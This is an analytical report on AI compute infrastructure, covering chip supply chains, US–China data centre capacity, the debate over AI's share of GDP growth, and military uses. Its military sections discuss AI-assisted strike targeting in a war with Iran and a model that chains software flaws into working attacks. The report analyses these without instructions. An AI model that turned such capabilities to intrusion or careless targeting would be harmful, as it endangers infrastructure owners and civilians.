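# AI infrastructure in economic and military strategy, and the contest between democracies and autocracies

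## What is AI infrastructure, and which countries have it?

AI infrastructure consists of the specialised chips used for artificial intelligence, the data centres that house them, and the power plants and grid connections that keep them running. Together they supply computing power, or compute. Companies need compute to build AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and to run them each time somebody uses one. Governments now treat compute as a strategic resource, much as they treated oil in the twentieth century, because they expect it to raise national income and strengthen their armed forces. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Many politicians, company heads and analysts also describe AI development as a contest that democracies must win against autocracies, above all China. Judging that description requires knowing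 which countries make the equipment and which ones have it.

### Training and inference

Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers again and again until it predicts a vast body of text well. Every adjustment takes arithmetic. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) takes around 10^26 operations. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, the job would take about 400 million years. Companies run hundreds of thousands of chips in parallel to finish it in a reasonable time. The final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research and development compute at the three developers that Ostrovsky charts. Most of the rest goes to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models.

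Inference means running a finished model for users. One reply takes some 100 trillion operations, and a trillion replies take about as much arithmetic as training a frontier model. A billion people would reach that total by sending a thousand messages each, and ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as programming with little supervision, take in and produce far more text per request than chatbots do. A country that wants to use AI widely therefore needs compute for as long as the use continues, even if someone else trained the model.

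### The supply chain

The supply chain for AI chips begins in the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses these machines to make nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though the company is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

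An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. This memory is the most expensive part of the chip, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on how many chips the industry could produce. The memory makers ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a single package, so Korean memory for an American chip usually passes through Taiwan.

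The companies best known for AI chips mostly design them and leave the manufacturing to TSMC. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia's designs made up over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google designs chips mainly for its own data centres, and Amazon and AMD have smaller shares. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

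In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) name ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as the chokepoints, because so few firms can do this work that a government with influence over one of them can decide who gets chips. None of the three is Chinese, but only Nvidia is American, and it depends on the other two. The United States shares its position in AI hardware with the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. A war or blockade around Taiwan would hurt every buyer of advanced chips, including China. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American one.

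The last links are the data centre and its electricity. An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of AI chips with their power and cooling. Electricity has many suppliers, so no single company can withhold it, but the equipment that generates and delivers it is scarce. Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes five, partly because many of the critical parts come from China. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028. American builders also tend to run short of grid connections. In 2023 a new source of power took five years on average to connect to the US grid, so some companies install gas turbines beside their data centres and generate their own electricity. China has less trouble supplying electricity, though its builders tend to run short of chips. Its electricity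 generation rose from a third of the American level in 2000 to nearly two and a half times that level in 2024, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report.

### What 100 megawatts means

The industry usually sizes a data centre by its IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware alone, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Figures from Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, provide ratios for converting megawatts into chips and money. According to Epoch AI's profile of the site, *Colossus 2*, the first cluster there had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in servers drawing about 210 MW, and by the summer of 2026 the whole site had reached 946 MW at a cost of $35.8 billion. The table applies those ratios, and converts megawatts into households using Ostrovsky's figure of 29 kilowatt-hours a day for the average American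 home.

| | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 chips | about 50,000 | about 500,000 |
| Capital cost | about $3.8 billion | about $38 billion |
| Average US households with the same demand | about 83,000 | about 830,000 |
| Comparison | twice the demand of Albany, New York | somewhat more than San Diego; one typical nuclear plant |

These conversions are rough. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to IT power, while data centres on average use only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so the two corrections partly cancel. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,246 MW and is the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Worldwide, AI data centres had tens of gigawatts of capacity by late 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW.

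IT equipment makes up about 80 percent of a data centre's capital cost, by a Bank of America estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. Operators replace this equipment every three to six years, whereas a railway or an oil field keeps its value for decades. A country that hosts a gigawatt of AI chips today will keep its place only if somebody continues to buy new ones, especially because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

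### Who is spending, and where the chips are

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated in June that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP, and that companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. Later forecasts are higher. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of roughly $764 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. These figures are second-hand, from a markets website, but the seven-to-one ratio is consistent with what other sources show about chips.

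Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the world's most powerful AI computing capacity was in the United States in 2025, compared with 14 percent in China and less than 5 percent in the European Union. All the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than a single site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI chip clusters in operation, even though South Korea supplies much of the memory used in AI chips.

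In a newer estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production data to trace where AI chips have gone since 2022. It found that 72 percent of the compute ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces the data. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but they were weaker. The 14 percent and 10 percent figures for China come from different methods and periods, so the difference between them does not by itself show a decline. By both estimates, the United States has roughly five to seven times as much compute as China.

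Location is also different from ownership. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it outside the United States. Many governments now fund "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under national control. But more than three-fifths of the projects in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. A host government can tax and inspect a data centre on its soil, but it does not automatically control the models inside and still needs foreign chips to replace old ones. National totals also include chips that do not serve frontier AI, and Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses.

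### The Horinger comparison

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Analysts compare capacity in H100-equivalents, which they calculate by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Horinger had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's profile of the site, *Huawei Horinger*, and Colossus 2 had 1,112,000.

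Horinger had 170 MW of IT power and had cost $6.4 billion, each about 18 percent of the figure for Colossus 2, but Huawei got 7 percent as much computation from it. A megawatt of Huawei's Ascend chips does about 40 percent as much computation as a megawatt of recent Nvidia chips, so China's plentiful electricity makes up for only part of the shortfall, and only where there are enough chips to use it.

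The 7 percent figure is out of date. Colossus 2 has grown to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, and Horinger now has about 5.5 percent of that capacity. China has a larger site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, which has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents and should reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. Even then, it would be far smaller than the largest American sites are today.

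Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report, describes how Epoch AI's analysts estimated these numbers, which Huawei did not supply. The analysts counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred the electrical capacity from that. They put the capacity of four buildings, one of them not yet running, at 286 MW. That is at least plausible, since the site's substation can carry 304 MW and its backup generators can supply 230 MW. They estimated the chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation, at about 105,000 of the Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B. To decide when a building had started running, they looked for the blur of moving fans on the cooling towers and, in one case, for cars parked out front.

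About 80 percent of such power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If the true capacity of Huawei's Horinger site were 1.4 times the estimate, it would still be only about a tenth of the figure for Colossus 2 in the comparison. National totals are less certain, because the satellite survey covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and sites under 100 MW are hard to find. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

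Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about how much compute China has. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute.

Counts by location also leave out remote access, the renting of computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country. China got roughly a fifth of its compute this way in November 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, arrived at a similar proportion, with about 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in foreign clouds.

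H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, which leaves out memory and the links between chips, and both matter a great deal in inference. When Epoch AI took them into account, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute alone had grown 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are good enough to show that the United States is far ahead in compute, but they are a poor guide to exactly how much useful work each side can do.

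### Dual-use technology and the democratic-versus-autocratic frame

AI data centres are a dual-use technology, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The chips that run a chatbot for a bank can also run software for an intelligence service. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give both civilian and military reasons for a country to host them. The host country gains construction spending, tax revenue and better access to AI for its firms. It also keeps control of the models and data its armed forces rely on, whereas a country that rents from foreign providers might lose access in a crisis.

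The democratic-versus-autocratic frame (the frame, for short) describes AI development as a contest between democratic and autocratic states over who leads and who sets the rules. *The Compute Coalition* uses the frame when it warns that authoritarian states with a lead in AI could remake the international order to suit themselves. But its ranking of ten countries by the returns on a new data centre puts the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy and an American partner, first.

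## How much does building data centres add to economic growth?

Data centres can raise a country's output in three ways. Building and equipping them pays construction workers, electricians and manufacturers. Investors who expect profits from AI bid up share prices, and households that own shares then spend more, which economists call the wealth effect. Firms that use AI may also get more done with the same staff. The first two effects raise demand, and last only while the spending continues and share prices stay high. Higher productivity can last for decades, and a firm can gain it without a data centre in its own country. Public debate often fails to separate the three effects, which is one reason estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 range from 92 percent to roughly zero.

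### Why imported chips cancel out of GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

GDP is the sum of household consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Statisticians subtract imports because consumption, investment and government spending all include purchases of foreign goods, and GDP measures only what the country itself produced. For example, one of Nvidia's GB200 server racks, which holds 72 AI chips, costs about $3 million (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). If an American company buys one from a factory in Mexico, investment and imports each rise by $3 million, and GDP doesn't change. The subtraction only removes what investment had already counted,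 so such imports don't drag growth down, although people often say they do.

Suppose companies spend $100 billion on American data centres, with 80 percent going to equipment, and import three-quarters of that equipment.

| | Spending | Imports | Added to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $80 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| Construction and other costs | $20 billion | none | $20 billion |
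| Total | $100 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion |

These proportions are realistic. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, cites 78 percent as equipment's share of data centre spending and 70 to 90 percent as the share of that equipment that is imported. At those rates, $100 billion of spending would add between $30 billion and $45 billion to American GDP.

The $40 billion raises the level of GDP. Growth is the change in GDP from one year to the next, so if companies spend another $100 billion the following year, data centres add nothing to that year's growth. If they spend $150 billion, the extra $50 billion adds $20 billion. Spending on data centres therefore has to keep rising to keep contributing to growth.

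### How much of American growth came from AI

In the most quoted estimate, from September 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of that year. Without them, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1 percent (Fortune, 2025). S&P Global put their share at 80 percent, but of growth in private domestic demand, which excludes trade.

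Economists who subtract imports estimate a much smaller contribution to growth. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed more than a percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports and almost 0.3 points after. Over the first nine months of the year, it accounted for about a fifth of growth. Joseph Politano, who writes an economics newsletter, credits AI with about 0.2 points of the 2.2 percent growth in 2025, and economists at Goldman Sachs put the contribution at "basically zero", according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

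| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Share of US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's 2025 calculation | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Evercore ISI, a research firm | First half of 2025 | No | 70% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Yes | about 20% |
| Politano | 2025 | Yes | about 9% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Yes | roughly zero |

Two other calculations put the figure at around 40 percent. Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis co-wrote an analysis that attributed 39 percent of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related business spending. She told The Spokesman-Review that this was probably the maximum, because the spending included software, computers and research that firms may have bought for other reasons. Carpinelli and colleagues also got about 40 percent, for the first half of the year, when they added up the output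 of technology industries instead of the spending on their products. That method leaves out foreign production from the start, but it counts all the output of industries such as computer systems design, most of which would exist without AI.

Subtracting imports may understate how much data centres add to growth. Nvidia designs its chips in California and earns large profits on them, but the hardware arrives from Asia or Mexico at full price. If statisticians fail to record the design work and profit as an American export, as Carpinelli and colleagues think possible, GDP figures understate what the country earned. Correcting for this would raise the lowest estimates somewhat, but would not restore the 92 percent figure.

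Furman's later estimate is far below his first. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting since 1996, to compare the actual economy with a simulated one in which spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, actual spending exceeded that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Assuming that 75 percent of the excess went on imports, a larger share than in the example above, he estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent.

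This 0.3 percent is a gain in the level of GDP that built up from mid-2024. At the 2025 growth rate of 2.2 percent a year, the economy would have grown by about 5 percent over the same period, so the buildout would account for roughly a sixteenth of that growth.

Unlike the accounting example, the model also allows for the fact that the money and workers could have gone elsewhere. When the economy is near full employment, extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates higher, which discourages housebuilding and other investment. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argues that AI firms' demand for capital is already crowding out investment in other sectors. Furman's figures are consistent with her argument. Private investment other than in computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and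 spending on new factories dropped 22 percent in a year. But the figures do not prove it, because factory building was also falling from a peak that federal subsidies had helped to create.

The stock market boom has added about as much to GDP as data centre construction, according to Furman's simulation. Seven companies account for around two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since the launch of ChatGPT. In the simulation, construction and the boom together raised GDP by 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman stresses that this is one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

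### Has AI made firms more productive?

Most of the hoped-for growth would have to come from productivity, or output per hour of work. Productivity depends on how widely AI is adopted across the economy, and surveys disagree widely about how far adoption has gone. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December that the US Census Bureau's business survey found 25.0 percent of establishments using AI and another 28.2 percent expecting to use it within six months. The share using AI was above 60 percent in computing and publishing. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable because the bureau broadened its question that month to cover AI in any business function.

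In April 2026, staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) compared the main surveys and found estimates of AI adoption by firms ranging from 18 to 78 percent for late 2025. Much of the gap comes from weighting. The lower figure counts every firm equally, while the higher one, from a different survey, weights firms by their number of employees, and large firms are more likely to use AI. Neither figure measures how much a firm uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the census data, reports that 57 percent of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three business functions or fewer.

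More people say that AI has made them productive than say it has raised their organisation's profits. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Eighty percent said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. About 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. People may overrate their own productivity, or use the time they save on work that earns nothing. Companies may also be passing the gains on to customers through lower prices, which would benefit the economy without raising profits.

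The broadest international evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper based on interviews with executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most of the interviews took place around the end of 2025. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese summary, 69 percent of the firms used AI, yet 89 percent of executives saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average gain over that period was 0.29 percent. Klement, in *High hopes*, notes that this is close to the 0.1 percent a year that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects over the coming decade. The executives predicted a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, though 60 percent of them expected none.

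National statistics so far only weakly support the optimists. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but that most of the rise began before generative AI spread. They think AI has had a small effect on overall productivity so far and expect a large one eventually. The economist Alex Imas, however, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, now sees signs of AI in the official figures. He changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision to them.

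The optimists explain the delay with a "J-curve". A firm that adopts a new technology first spends time and money training staff and reorganising work. The benefits come later, so measured productivity stalls or dips before it climbs. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that the climb started in 2025. Electricity and computers are good precedents for the theory, but it is hard to test because in the first few years a technology that will eventually raise productivity looks much like one that never will.

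Forecasts for the coming years vary even more. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, experienced forecasters and members of the public were surveyed, and each group's median forecast was 2.5 percent annual GDP growth. A typical official or private forecast for the medium run is 2.0 percent. An extra half a point a year would make the economy about 5 percent larger after ten years, many times what Furman attributes to construction. The Forecasting Research Institute and its collaborators finished the survey, which included 69 leading economists, in February 2026, so the answers predate most of this year's models.

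*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates economic growth from technology companies' investment. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and should spend about twice that in 2026. The paper assumes they are acting rationally, and so expect enough profit to justify the spending, then works backwards to the productivity boom that would produce such profits. According to the summary in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, GDP would be 5 to 58 percentage points higher by 2030. The range is wide largely because the AI sector could take over anywhere from 8 to 39 percent of the economy. Because the method relies on the companies' expectations, it would overstate growth if they are overinvesting.

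### What a host country gains and pays

Most of the evidence so far concerns the United States. Other host countries get a smaller share of the gains because they own less of the industry. The first gains are construction jobs. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that American construction employment tied to data centres has risen 319,000 above trend since 2022, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

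Data centres create few permanent jobs. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that running a 72-chip rack costs $190,000 a year, including $105,000 for electricity and $25,000 for maintenance. A 100 MW data centre would hold about 700 such racks and spend around $17 million a year maintaining them. If all of that went on wages, at $150,000 a person including benefits, it would pay for a little over 100 people at a site that cost more than $3 billion. Security guards and office staff would add to that number, but few industries spend as much for each job they create.

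Tax revenue can be worth more than the jobs, especially to a small town with a large site on its property-tax roll. But many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax to attract builders, and the equipment loses taxable value quickly because its working life is so short. Profits are even harder to tax because, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, the prices a multinational charges its own subsidiaries affect where its profits appear. A host may therefore have billions of dollars of computation but only modest taxable income.

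Electricity is the main cost to neighbours. A utility that builds new lines and power plants for a data centre normally recovers the money through its rates. Unless regulators make the data centre pay for what it needs, households cover part of the bill and may keep paying for unused capacity if the owner cancels or leaves early. A data centre that pays in full can also lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. The outcome depends mostly on the contract and the regulator. Many cooling systems also evaporate water, which matters most in dry places. Systems that recirculate their water use much less of it but often need more electricity.

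Some of the costs reach people who live nowhere near a data centre, including those in countries that host none, through higher prices. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that demand from AI companies has pushed up the price of memory chips, which is now making consumer electronics more expensive. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on prices have been large enough to raise overall US inflation.

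*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject on 3 November 2026, out of 41 measures in 10 states by CNBC's count. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026), which lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons. Such measures tend to appear where people have already organised against a project, so the results are weak evidence of national opinion. They are still an obstacle for builders, because a company needs permission from the particular town where it has found land and power.

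### Is it better to host data centres or to use AI?

Governments that court data centres often assume that a country must host AI infrastructure to prosper from AI, and on paper the case looks strong. Carpinelli and colleagues describe a rack that costs $4.5 million to install, including the building, power and cooling. In October 2025, large cloud companies rented out such racks for at least $6.6 million a year each. At that price, a rack would pay for itself in about a year. A gigawatt site with nearly 7,000 racks would bring in about $46 billion a year, and if it sold its services to foreigners or domestic consumers, nearly all of that revenue would count towards the host country's GDP.

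That calculation is probably too generous, because Carpinelli and colleagues used list prices and assumed full use, while large customers negotiate discounts. The three biggest cloud companies had combined revenue of around $350 billion over four quarters, most of it probably from conventional services. This suggests that renting out AI chips does not yet repay the industry's investment within a year.

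GDP is also the wrong measure for a host country that does not own the data centre, because it counts everything produced there, including profits that belong to foreigners. If an American company owned the gigawatt site, the profits would go abroad, and much of the remaining revenue would be spent on imported replacement chips. The host would keep about $1.3 billion a year in taxes, land rent and part of the running costs.

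For a country with a GDP of $1 trillion, the 1.4 percent productivity gain that executives expect from using AI over three years would be worth $14 billion a year, before paying for the AI. Even the 0.29 percent gain they reported for the past three years would be worth $2.9 billion. These numbers are rough, and the larger gain may not happen, but they suggest that a country that hosts a gigawatt of data centres and barely uses AI would do worse than one that rents its AI from abroad and uses it well.

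Firms do not need a local data centre to start using AI. In the executive survey, 59 percent of Australian firms and 65 percent of German firms used AI, compared with 78 percent in the United States. Australia and Germany have far fewer AI chips than the United States, but the gap in adoption is much smaller. That gap may have more to do with the mix of industries or the size of firms than with where the chips are.

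Hosting data centres is easier to justify as insurance than as a source of growth. When capacity runs short, providers can ration access or raise prices, and a government with data centres on its territory has more say over who gets served. It can also ask for reserved computing time for its universities, for example, in return for land and power. This bargaining power weakens after construction if the host depends on the same foreign company for its next generation of chips. For national income, ownership and use matter considerably more than location. The military case for hosting rests on control in a crisis, and a larger economy also leaves a government more to spend on defence.

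### What would happen if the investment stopped?

A few companies make most of the investment. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, calculates that the five largest cloud companies were spending the equivalent of 2 percent of US GDP on capital investment in early 2026, twice the share a year earlier. They are now the five largest capital spenders in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Wachter and Wachter warn that the biggest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with this spending.

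These companies also own stakes in some of their customers. Between 2019 and 2023 Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI, which used Microsoft's cloud to run its models. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. Such deals let a young company pay for computing by selling shares, which is reasonable if its sales grow. But some of the cloud company's revenue is then money it supplied itself. If the AI developer fails, the cloud company loses both a customer and an investment, and the chips it bought to serve that customer may be hard to rent to others at the old price.

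In Furman's model, if data-centre spending fell back and the AI gains in the stock market disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would be a slowdown, well short of a recession. However, the model treats a bust as a boom in reverse. Real busts can be worse, because companies that borrowed during the boom default and lenders then cut off other borrowers too. The job market also has little room to absorb losses. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, and an economist quoted by Lichtenberg described employment related to data centres as the one area that "continues to be a bright spot".

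The imports that reduce the boom's contribution to American growth would also limit the domestic damage from a bust. In the illustrative example, cancelling $100 billion of data centres would reduce American GDP by $40 billion and foreign suppliers' sales by $60 billion. Much of the foreign loss would fall on Taiwan and South Korea, whose economies are far smaller than America's.

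## How does computing capacity become military capability?

Armed forces gain from computing power in four ways. They can run AI models during operations to sort intelligence, plan strikes or break into networks. Their laboratories can use computing power to design weapons. A country that grows richer from AI can pay for larger forces. A country with secure data centres at home can keep using AI in a crisis, whatever foreign suppliers decide. The computing power required ranges from a single server to a supercomputer. Armed forces also need resources that data centres cannot supply, such as trained staff and ammunition.

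### Running models in operations

The best-documented case is Maven Smart System, the targeting software that Palantir supplies to the US armed forces. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of enemy positions. AI models then identify and rank possible targets. Officers check the targets, match them with weapons and order the strikes, then use new images to decide whether to strike again. The software speeds up the sorting and matching, which used to occupy large staffs.

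The United States used Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, confirmed that they used AI tools but did not name them. He said the tools could cut work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions, DefenseScoop reports. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which draws on the Washington Post and the Guardian, identifies Claude as one of the models in Maven. The system reportedly suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority.

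The opening pace did not last. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Maven could presumably produce targets as fast in the third week as on the first day, so munitions, aircraft and the number of targets still worth hitting probably limited the pace. Planners also tend to prepare target lists long before a war, so it is hard to credit the first day's total to software alone.

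The number of targets struck also does not show whether they were the right ones. The White House said all were legitimate military targets, but the New York Times and other media reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. Without access to the target files, outsiders cannot tell whether a given error came from a model, old intelligence or an officer in a hurry. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that as such tools become routine, armed forces may trade human consideration for speed.

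The US defence department wants to give AI models to all three million of its staff. If each of them sent a hundred messages a day, and each reply took 100 trillion operations, the total would be roughly 3 × 10^22 operations a day. About 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do this if they averaged a tenth of their peak speed of about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s. AI agents would need far more compute: if they processed a hundred times as much text for each person, the department would need 170,000 chips, or more than a tenth of Colossus 2.

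Some military computing cannot happen in a data centre. If the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone needs a model small enough to run on board.

### Cyber operations and Claude Mythos Preview

In cyber operations, a civilian model can have military value almost as soon as it is finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find flaws in software and combine several of them into a working attack without human help. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, access to the model let the makers of the Firefox browser fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025.

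Firefox's engineers used the model for defence, but an intelligence service could use the same ability to enter systems before their owners repair them. Anthropic, which cites Mythos in its case for tighter export controls, argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. The Firefox figures are strong evidence that the model finds flaws quickly, but weaker evidence about intrusions, because an attacker must also know which systems matter, get access to them and stay hidden long enough to do something useful. The attacker's advantage shrinks as defenders install repairs, which may take days for a browser and years for a power plant's control system.

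In cyber operations, training and inference also matter to a military in different ways. Using a model to search for software flaws takes a modest share of a data centre, but creating the model takes a frontier developer's whole research programme. Governments can benefit from that programme without paying for it if the developer cooperates or somebody steals the model.

### Designing weapons

Engineers have used computers to design weapons since the 1940s. To study a missile, for example, they divide the air around it into millions of small cells and calculate the pressure and temperature in each, then change the missile's shape and repeat the calculation. An AI model trained on thousands of finished simulations can shorten this cycle by estimating the next result in seconds, so that engineers run the full calculation only for promising designs.

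Chinese procurement notices show that useful simulation work can require few chips. In April 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought computing services to simulate structures and fluid flow. The contract required at least 24 Nvidia A100 chips and was worth 375,000 yuan, or about $50,000, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters report. El Capitan, the supercomputer that simulates American nuclear weapons, is far larger, with about 44,000 AMD chips. It draws around 30 MW, about a thirtieth of the power of a gigawatt computing site.

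AI data centres are not always suited to the physics simulations used in weapons design. Many of these simulations need 64-bit numbers, whereas AI models run well on 8-bit or even 4-bit ones, and the designers of some newer AI chips have sacrificed 64-bit speed for AI performance. Weapons designers also need measurements from wind tunnels and firing ranges to check their results, and then a factory to build the weapon. One project in the Pentagon's 2026 strategy aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". That is conceivable for software, such as a new jamming signal, but not for a missile.

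### A larger economy and tax base

Computing capacity adds to military capability most slowly through economic growth, which increases the money available for defence. Furman estimates that the data-centre buildout has raised American GDP by 0.3 percent, which is about $90 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. The United States spends roughly 3 percent of GDP on defence. At that share, the armed forces would get $2.7 billion of the gain, about the price of one destroyer. If AI made the economy 5 percent larger after a decade, as the median forecast implies, 3 percent of the gain would be $45 billion a year.

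This route requires no domestic compute, but the government has to be able to tax the gains. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that if automation moves income from wages to company profits, countries that host none of the companies' activity could lose tax revenue with nothing to replace it. Turning money into ships and missiles also takes years, so wealth helps more in a long rivalry than in an imminent war.

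### Capacity that no foreign supplier can cut off

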